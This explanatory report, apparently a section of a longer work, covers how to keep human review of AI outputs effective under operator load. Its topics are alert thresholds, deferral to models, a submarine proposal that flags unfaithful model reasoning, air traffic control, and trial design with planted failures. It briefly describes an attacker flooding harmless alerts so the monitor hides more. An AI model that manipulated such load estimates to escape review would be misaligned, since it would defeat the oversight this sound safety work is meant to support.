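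### When the operator cannot answer

A system that raises its threshold under load therefore needs another way to handle the outputs it no longer reports. It can send them to someone else, slow down or stop the automation, or go to a safe state.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum review load for each reviewer. If the load exceeds it, the system must add delay, pause low-priority AI agents or bring in more reviewers. Unlike raising the threshold, slowing the automation reduces errors as well as alerts. Halving the model's output from 600 to 300 an hour halves both, which relieves the overload.

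*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on AI agents, would regulate how often an agent escalates decisions to humans. A flood of approval requests would lead to either narrower limits on what the agent may do or a requirement for a second approver. Narrowing the agent's scope reduces the work. A second approver may catch some mistakes but is a poor remedy when attention is already short, because each case then occupies two people.

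Stopping is safe for some jobs, such as processing payments, where doubtful ones can be held until morning, but not for flying an aircraft. For critical infrastructure, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, recommend fully automating tasks such as balancing a power grid within milliseconds, because people are too slow. For high-consequence decisions such as restoring service after a failure, they want a person to approve each action first. They expect systems to switch between such arrangements, partly according to the operator's cognitive load. Switching to human approval during an emergency adds work, so the system should first check that someone is free to do it.

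Some researchers propose giving more decisions to the model when the operator tires. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, train software to divide cases between a model and a person based on how hard each case is and how many the person has already handled. Late in a session, even a hard case may go to the model. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, instead estimate the person's current reliability from the accuracy of that person's recent answers. They cite a study in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning but 72% in the late morning.

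Both methods beat systems that ignored changes in human performance, but the tests used simulated people. Zhang and colleagues assume that a person does not recover during a session, so their simulation cannot show the value of a break. Mou and colleagues' software learns about a person only from the cases it sends them, so if it stops sending cases after a run of mistakes, it gets no new evidence that the person has recovered. Feedback may also be late or missing. For example, a hospital may not learn for months whether a diagnosis was right.

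Giving a hard case to the model makes sense only if the model is more likely to be right than the tired person. If both are likely to be wrong, the case should wait or go to someone else.

### A submarine as a sensor of its operator

In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) describe a system that would combine the two supports without sensors on the body. The operator is a Fire Control Technician on a submarine, who handles the combat control system and, in their scenario, also watches a cybersecurity display for a network of nearly a thousand devices. An AI system flags anomalies and writes out its reasoning for the technician to review. A warning about hidden malicious software may appear in the same list as a notice about old printer firmware. Some alerts need repairs that the crew cannot make at sea, and others never clear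 because they result from how the system was installed.

The system would estimate the technician's load from telemetry, the data that the submarine already records about itself.

| Signal | High load | Medium load | Low load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency or self-defence | Weapon powered, torpedo in the water, person overboard or countermeasures active | | |
| Depth | Periscope depth or surfaced transit | Surfaced to communicate, or docked | Deep |
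| Vessels tracked | More than 15 | 5 to 15 | Fewer than 5, or all beyond about 3 nautical miles |
| Hull openings | Torpedo tube or dry deck shelter open | | |
| Manoeuvres | Three or more in the past hour | | |
| Training | | | Training displays or simulated data active |

A separate estimate covers cyber exposure, the chance that current outside connections could let in a real attack. High load raises the threshold for low-value alerts, and high exposure lowers it. During a routine communications window, load is low and exposure is high, so the technician would see more alerts. While the submarine is evading a torpedo and has no outside connection, the technician would see fewer.

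The system also estimates the risk of each AI output from the model's confidence, signs that the written reasoning may not match how the model reached its answer, and the length of that reasoning. It then chooses one of four actions:

- handle the output automatically and log it
- show the technician only the riskiest step in the reasoning
- ask the technician to check all of the reasoning
- send the case to a cyber team on shore, if the submarine can communicate.

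Conklin and colleagues reject body sensors as invasive, fragile and unacceptable on a submarine's watch floor. Telemetry needs no consent form, cleaning or recalibration when the watch changes, and it produces no new emissions. It would also be easier for an employer on land to use lawfully in the EU, where the ban on inferring emotions covers only biometric data.

Automating more under load could teach the technician to approve outputs without reading them, so the system has two safeguards. It keeps every output it handled automatically so that an auditor can check what it hid from the technician. It also makes the technician review a sample of outputs at intervals, which maintains skill and gives some protection against complacency.

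Conklin and colleagues report no trial. They call their main claim, that telemetry predicts how well people review outputs, "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result". The rules still need calibration against recorded data and human performance, and some of them will probably change.

The number of vessels tracked may be a poor guide to load, and the number that require a decision would probably be a better one. In the tone experiment, people missed more alarms when they had more aircraft to guide, but the number of other aircraft they monitored made no significant difference. Research conflicts on whether visual crowding makes people miss sounds. According to *The unnoticed zoo*, 21 of 28 people noticed a tone during a visually simple task and only 7 during a visually crowded one, but four later experiments by other researchers failed to reproduce the effect.

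An attacker might also manipulate the estimate of the technician's capacity. Conklin and colleagues exclude some signals, such as how often the display changes, for this reason. But they include the number of alerts, so someone who triggered hundreds of harmless ones might make the system hide more alerts.

The proposal is least clear about the most dangerous combination, high load with high exposure. In one place, high exposure lowers the threshold regardless of load, but in another, the outcome depends on how important the alert is and whether the submarine can reach the shore team. A designer would have to settle which rule applies before building the system.

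Telemetry also cannot show what the person is doing. In Tempe, it would probably have indicated a low load while the operator was watching her phone. A technician asleep during a quiet, deep transit would also appear to have spare capacity. An employer worried about drowsiness or distraction still needs a camera, a second person or regular prompts that the operator must respond to.

### Sharing the load in air traffic control

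Air traffic control already has ways to adjust an operator's load to the situation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses air traffic control as an example for its framework on human oversight. The example includes AI tools that predict traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, warn of collisions and recommend new routes. The paper lists controllers' heavy workload among the reasons oversight of these tools could fail.

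Each controller handles one sector of airspace. Supervisors use a display of the traffic in each sector to decide when to merge quiet sectors or split busy ones. Splitting a sector gives half the aircraft to another controller, so the alarm threshold need not rise for either of them. A split requires a spare controller, and the two must then coordinate aircraft that cross the new boundary. A forecast 20 minutes ahead gives the supervisor time to arrange the split before the overload begins.

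Controllers and supervisors can also switch off an AI function that gives too many false alerts or implausible predictions, and return to manual procedures. This removes a source of interruptions but gives the controller more to work out alone, so it would be safest to split the sector first. Many organisations also have a basic backup in case the whole system fails, with just enough functions to land every aircraft.

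Gaube and colleagues assign engineers and experienced controllers to look for longer-term problems, including alert fatigue and gradual changes in the model's accuracy. Changes to a system often must run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers use them. The main measure of success is the number and severity of safety incidents, and late arrivals are secondary.

A few weeks without an incident are weak evidence when incidents are rare. If nothing goes wrong in four weeks of round-the-clock simulation (672 hours), the true rate could still be as high as one incident every 224 hours, at 95% confidence. Testers can learn more in the same time by causing failures on purpose.

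### A trial with four groups

Trials of adaptive automation have tested ways to manage the operator's load, and trials of confidence displays have tested giving operators information about the machine, but neither shows whether the two supports work better together. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign operators to get one support, the other, both or neither.

| | No confidence alarm | Confidence alarm |
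|---|---|---|
| **No response to load** | Neither support | Alarm with a fixed threshold |
| **Response to load** | Tasks shared or slowed under high load | Alarm threshold and recipient also depend on load |

Operators without the confidence alarm would get sham alerts to check randomly chosen outputs. They should get about as many alerts as the other operators. Otherwise, a benefit might come from the alarm keeping people awake rather than from the information in the model's confidence. Sham alerts can also distract people and make the real alarm look better than it is, so each operator should also work one session with no alerts.

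The researchers need failures whose timing and correct answer they know. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests planting artificial failures, outputs already known to be bad, or replays of near misses among the cases that people review. Waiting for real failures takes too long. If one occurs in every 500 hours of supervision, each group would need 120,000 hours to collect 240 of them.

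The researchers' choice of which failures to plant, and when, can decide the result. If every planted failure has a low confidence score, the alarm will catch them all and seem much more effective than it would in real use. In the worked design, about 70% of errors trigger an alert at the 3.3% threshold, so about 30% of the planted failures should trigger no alert. Half of the planted failures should come during busy periods, because that is when a combined system ought to help most. The trial should run in a simulator, or the system should block planted failures from taking effect if the operator misses them.

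Planted failures must also be rare enough, because operators who meet one every ten minutes will be more watchful than they are at work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested AI reviewers on drafts that sometimes contained a wrong figure. A reviewer told that the error rate was 3%, when it was really 30%, looked up about seven fewer figures. People may react differently, but the research that the NTSB reviewed after Tempe also found that people detect failures less well when failures are rare.

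The researchers should measure three outcomes:

- **Failures caught in time.** This is the most important outcome, and researchers should report it separately for busy and quiet periods and for failures with and without an alert.
- **Response time.** If the researchers time only the failures that operators caught, a group that caught just the obvious ones will look fast. They should count a missed failure as taking the maximum time allowed.
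- **Performance on the other task.** An alarm that makes an operator catch one more failure but neglect the rest of the process may do net harm. Correct outputs that operators wrongly change belong here too.

Langer and colleagues point out that nobody knows how often to repeat such tests, for example after a software update or a change of staff. They suggest using a checklist first and testing people only where the checklist is inconclusive. A checklist cannot show how load and alarms interact, so this is a good candidate for a test.

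### How many planted failures the trial needs

Suppose that operators with neither support catch 40% of the planted failures. Those with only the response to load catch 45%, those with only the alarm catch 55%, and those with both catch 70%. To compare two groups with catch rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of failures each group needs is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

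The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of finding one that does. To detect a difference between 55% and 70%, *n* is 7.84 × 0.4575 / 0.0225, or about 160.

This formula treats every failure as independent, but an inattentive operator will miss several. If each operator faces six planted failures and results from the same operator have a correlation of 0.1, the required number of failures is 1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5 times as large.

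| Question | Failures per group if independent | After the correction | Operators per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are both supports better than neither? (70% against 40%) | 40 | 60 | 10 |
| Are both better than the alarm alone? (70% against 55%) | 160 | 240 | 40 |
| Do the supports strengthen each other? | 740 | 1,110 | 185 |

The last question is whether the two supports together add 10 percentage points beyond the sum of their separate gains. The alarm alone adds 15 points and the response to load adds 5, so without any interaction the two together should reach 60%. Reaching 70% means that each support makes the other more useful. Showing this takes far more data because chance affects the results of all four groups.

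An employer choosing what to install mainly needs to know whether both supports together work better than the alarm alone. Even that comparison takes 160 operators across the four groups, more than most control rooms employ. Testing each operator on 12 failures instead of six helps only a little, because the correction rises to 2.1 and each group still needs 28 operators. Suppliers or several employers together are better placed to run the trial. A single employer can run a smaller trial to look for large effects and serious harm, but a result of "no significant difference" would not prove that the second support is useless.

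### Checks once the system is in use

The supports may stop working after a successful trial because the model changes, operators learn the alarm's patterns, and sensors wear out. The employer should track each measure separately for busy and quiet periods, since an average can hide a failure that occurs only under load.

| Check | How to measure it | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per hour | Count for each operator's desk | New alerts arrive before operators finish the last one |
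| Share acted on | True alerts that led to a correction, divided by all true alerts | A sharp fall in busy hours |
| Share true | Later review of a sample of alerts | Below *c* / (*r* × *L*) |
| Misses | Random checks of outputs without an alert | More errors than the confidence scores predict |
| Sensor dropout | Share of the shift with no usable signal | More dropout in busy hours or for certain operators |
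| Planted failures | Share that operators catch | No better than before installation |

No single number of alerts is safe everywhere. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts in a shift overrode more of them than nurses who received fewer than 10. The nurses with more alerts may also have had sicker patients, and some of the data were self-reported. Twenty alerts a shift is two or three an hour, well below the limits for process plants, so employers should look for the point at which their own operators stop responding.

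The share of true alerts that operators act on gives *r* in the cost rule. If operators correct 60% of the errors behind true alerts in quiet hours but 20% in busy ones, the employer has measured the change assumed at the start of this section. The share of alerts that are true then shows whether the alarm is worth using. In the worked design, 14% of the alerts at the 3.3% threshold are true, which is well above the break-even point of 3.3% in quiet hours but far below the 30% needed in busy hours.

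Detecting a change in the rate of missed errors takes many checks. At the 3.3% threshold, about 0.67% of the outputs without an alert are wrong. A random check of 300 of these outputs would find about two errors, or about four if the error rate doubled, and a difference that small could easily be chance. With 1,500 checks, the expected counts are 10 and 20, which is a much clearer difference. At 50 checks a day, this would take a month, and someone other than the operator on duty could do the checks.

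These checks can also correct errors that the alarm misses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the review of payments in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors that the AI flagged, 17 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors by reviewing only flagged cases, and 24 met it when other cases also received ordinary review.

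Sensor dropout needs its own check because a monitor without a signal may look as if it has found nothing wrong. Operators move and talk more when they are busy, so dropout may be most common during the overload the monitor is supposed to detect. Telemetry can fail too, for example if the system keeps using an old traffic count after a data link breaks.

Employers should decide in advance what would make them withdraw a support, because people who have paid for a system will be tempted to explain away bad results. They would have good reason to withdraw it if the share of true alerts stayed below the break-even point after an adjustment, if operators caught no more of the planted failures, if their other work got worse, or if they began to silence the alarm or cover the sensor. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from patients'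 wearable monitors and found mainly negative effects in 30 of them. In some hospitals, staff had deliberately disabled alarms because earlier experience had exhausted the nurses.

Employers can withdraw one support and keep the other. If the load estimate is poor but the alarm works, they can return the alarm to a fixed threshold and share out the work by counting tasks. They should tell operators before they turn an alarm off and arrange more random checks for a while, because people who have learned to rely on its silence may keep doing so.
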